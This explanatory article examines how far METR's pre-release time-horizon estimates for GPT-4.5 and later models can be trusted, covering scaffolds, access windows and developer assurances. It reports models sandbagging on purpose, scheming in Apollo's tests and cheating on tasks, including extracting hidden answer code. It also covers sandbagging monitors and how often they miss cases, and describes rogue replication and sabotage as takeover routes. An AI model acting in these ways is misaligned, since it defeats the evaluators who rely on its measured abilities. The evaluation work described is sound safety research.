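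Chan was discussing METR's tests of o1. METR had judged about 70% of the failures in those tests to be spurious, meaning they probably didn't reflect a real limit of the model. Chan cautioned that METR used "spurious" broadly, and estimated from earlier models that a little work would fix about half of such failures. METR's staff had made o1-preview a substantially better agent with only a few days of work. Its coding improved again after release, when people ran it in scaffolds such as AIDE.

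Evaluators can get closer to an upper limit on what a model can do if they have an advantage over later users. Chan's examples were access to a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse requests, and permission to do a small amount of fine-tuning. If evaluators fail even with these advantages, users without them will probably fail too. OpenAI had similarly given experts a model that would not refuse them in its early tests of biological risk. But Chan said that evaluators rarely get much of an advantage, for practical and economic reasons.

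OpenAI describes no such advantage for METR with GPT-4.5, and users would have much longer than a week to find better ways of running the model. OpenAI calls its own results a lower bound and says that more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolds could bring out behaviour that neither its own nor its outside partners' tests had shown. METR's 30-minute estimate could be too low for the same reasons, in addition to its statistical error.

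### Seven days of access

A full time-horizon measurement now takes METR at least one to two weeks. According to METR, staff first set up access to the model and learn how it behaves, which for an unreleased model includes debugging an unfamiliar interface. They try out scaffolds on a small development set of tasks and fix spurious failures. They then launch about 1,000 attempts on a larger test set, six for each task. These should take a day, but staff often have to restart them because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair. Finally, they look for cheating and check that the model had enough tokens to finish its work.

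The direction of the error depends on which steps METR shortened. Less work on the scaffold would lower the score. Weaker checks for cheating would raise it, because an undetected cheat counts as a success. Fewer attempts would add noise in both directions. Seven days is at the bottom of METR's range, and METR could have continued its analysis after its access ended. The range also describes METR's practice in 2026, when it had a larger set of tasks than in early 2025.

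Problems with the model itself can use up much of an evaluator's time with it. In November 2025, METR spent two weeks evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. Eight days after METR got access, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. With GPT-4.5, a warning that late would have come after METR had lost access.

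### A scaffold tuned for o1

A scaffold is built on assumptions about the model, such as how it writes commands and how much it plans before acting. o1 reasons at length before it answers, and GPT-4.5 does not. A scaffold that leaves planning to the model would suit o1 better, so METR's choice of scaffold probably understated GPT-4.5's ability relative to o1's. Their time horizons were only nine minutes apart, and the scaffold could account for some or all of that gap.

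The comparison with GPT-4o may instead overstate GPT-4.5's lead. METR had run GPT-4o in its basic scaffold, so some of that lead could come from better software around GPT-4.5.

OpenAI's agentic tasks had a similar weakness, since they used a simple tool harness that OpenAI had written for o1. If GPT-4.5 handled o1's command format badly, METR's and OpenAI's results could both be too low and still agree. However, OpenAI also tried other elicitation methods, including custom scaffolds and prompts where it thought them relevant. GPT-4.5 still scored below o1 on most of the tests, which makes a large hidden lead over o1 unlikely.

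### The earlier checkpoint

An earlier checkpoint is usually somewhat weaker than the finished model, because developers keep training the model to improve it. The size of the improvement can vary between tests. When OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 before and after safety measures, its score stayed the same on the multiple-choice interview questions, rose by three points on SWE-bench Verified, and rose by 15 points on the agentic tasks. METR's tasks are more like the agentic tasks than the interview questions, so if METR's checkpoint differed from the released model in the same way, the effect on the horizon could have been considerable.

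Later training can also lower a score. On long questions about making biological weapons, GPT-4.5 scored up to 59% before the safety measures. After them it scored zero because it refused to answer. Refusals matter less for METR's tasks, which are mostly ordinary software work, so testing an earlier checkpoint more likely lowered METR's estimate than raised it.

### Sandbagging

Apollo Research, which tested GPT-4.5 for scheming, found that the model sometimes underperformed on purpose. Apollo ran six kinds of test in which scheming was the most effective way for the model to reach its assigned goal. GPT-4.5 schemed in three of them, and o1 schemed in all six. In one of the three, GPT-4.5 deliberately did badly on multiplication questions, though less consistently than o1.

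This shows that GPT-4.5 could sandbag if a prompt gave it a reason to. It is much weaker evidence that the model sandbagged for METR, whose tasks involve work such as fixing code or training a model and give the agent no goal that failure would serve. METR's results also agreed with OpenAI's benchmarks, so GPT-4.5 would have had to underperform by similar amounts on both. Still, a score alone can't rule out sandbagging, and OpenAI doesn't mention any check for it by METR.

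### Could the error have changed the conclusion?

METR has not published the size of these errors for GPT-4.5, but its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives an idea of how large they can be, because METR repeated its measurement of that model under different conditions.

| Change to the measurement | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's main result | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| OpenAI's Codex scaffold instead of METR's | under 1 hour |
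| Without seven faulty tasks | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Cheating counted as success | about 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Without the faulty tasks, and cheating counted as success | about 5 hours 15 minutes |

The scaffold made the largest difference, close to a factor of three, although METR could not run the scaffolds on exactly the same tasks. OpenAI had built Codex for its own programming products, but it did worse than METR's scaffold. METR suspects that the workflows Codex was designed around don't suit these tasks.

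If METR's estimate for GPT-4.5 was half the true value, its horizon was one hour, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. GPT-4.5 would then have ranked above o1 instead of below it.

Only a far larger error would have changed the conclusion on autonomy risk. Even if a better scaffold had tripled the horizon, removing faulty tasks had added 28%, as it did for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and statistical error had halved the estimate, the horizon would still have been just under four hours.

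In November 2025, METR judged even a 20-hour time horizon too low for the two dangers it considered most important: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and rogue replication, in which AI systems avoid being shut down while acquiring and keeping the resources they need to run independently of people. METR had projected the growth in OpenAI's horizons six months ahead on pessimistic assumptions. This gave 13 hours and 25 minutes, and METR took 20 hours as a cautious limit.

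METR gave reasons to think that agents at this level would still fall short. Speeding up research tenfold would require handing nearly all the engineering to AI, because in at least some areas checking and correcting an AI's code takes more than a tenth as long as writing it. Rogue replication would require an agent to work reliably while police and fraud investigators tried to stop it. An agent with a 20-hour horizon would still fail half the time on tasks such as setting up a language model to keep running through hardware failures.

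The 20-hour limit is 40 times GPT-4.5's estimated horizon, and the errors described here don't come close to that size, even combined. But the comparison applies a judgement that METR made later, after nine more months of seeing what agents did in practice. The comparison also assumes that a longer horizon means more danger. METR noted that AI systems might contribute to a takeover by sabotaging work at AI companies, even if they could do neither of the things it had assessed.

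Evidence from early 2025 supports the same conclusion without relying on the 20-hour limit. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools, though they thought the tools had made them faster. The models of the time had horizons of about an hour, which GPT-4.5 would also have had if its true horizon was twice METR's estimate. A model at that level was very unlikely to make AI researchers ten times as fast.

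### What fuller access changed

METR had more information when it evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025. It used AI to review the model's written reasoning. According to METR, this review caught many cases of cheating and helped it determine that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about whether anything in the model or its training could make METR's results misleading. The answers made METR more confident in both its capability measurements and its monitoring.

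OpenAI gave assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that addressed most of the doubts that remain about GPT-4.5. The company said that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it had shared any elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically. It also said it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results. METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them.

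METR could partly check for sandbagging itself. It examined 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning, using an AI monitor for some and reading others directly. The monitor flagged seven for possible sandbagging, but human reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. The monitor could also have missed cases, since the same kind of monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test. METR called its evidence on sandbagging weak.

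OpenAI also had to approve the report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before METR could publish it, and had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and says it changed none of its conclusions because of the review. It still told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The GPT-5 report had gone through a similar review. Lucas Sato of METR said the material removed from it included details of the assurance checklist and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and that the removals did not affect METR's conclusions or tone.

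By June 2026, OpenAI was giving METR much of the access it had lacked with GPT-4.5. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's scaffold. OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents in which the model had misbehaved, but kept the right to approve the report.

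Even so, METR could not get a reliable time horizon, because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider either figure robust. It relied partly on OpenAI's benchmark scores to conclude that the model was not far ahead of others, much as it had compared its own GPT-4.5 results with OpenAI's.

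A shortage of hard tasks also made it difficult for METR to set upper limits on models' abilities. When METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, also in June, it could not find the model's limit. For a later version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text.

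### Days or weeks

In July 2026, some other evaluators told Axios that they had far less time than before to study models ahead of release, in some cases days instead of weeks. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage cap, so they could not run large or thorough tests. Evaluators could therefore learn much less from a week of such access than from a week of unrestricted use.

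Chan, who had left METR by then, told Axios that evaluators get short testing windows and limited access because they depend on the companies' goodwill. Axios quotes no developer's reply about testing time. Two months later, METR still got ten business days with Opus 5.5, more than it had with GPT-4.5.

Developers have explained why they keep some information private. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of what it knows could help malicious actors, and that other details, such as those about computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. It responded by giving a METR team "employee-like access" from October 2026 and having the team publish its conclusions. METR accepts part of this argument and considers it reasonable for developers to check outside reports for confidential technical details.

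The first results of this approach appear in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on far more internal information than a test of a single model could provide. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The agreement allowed METR to tell readers that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on that evidence.
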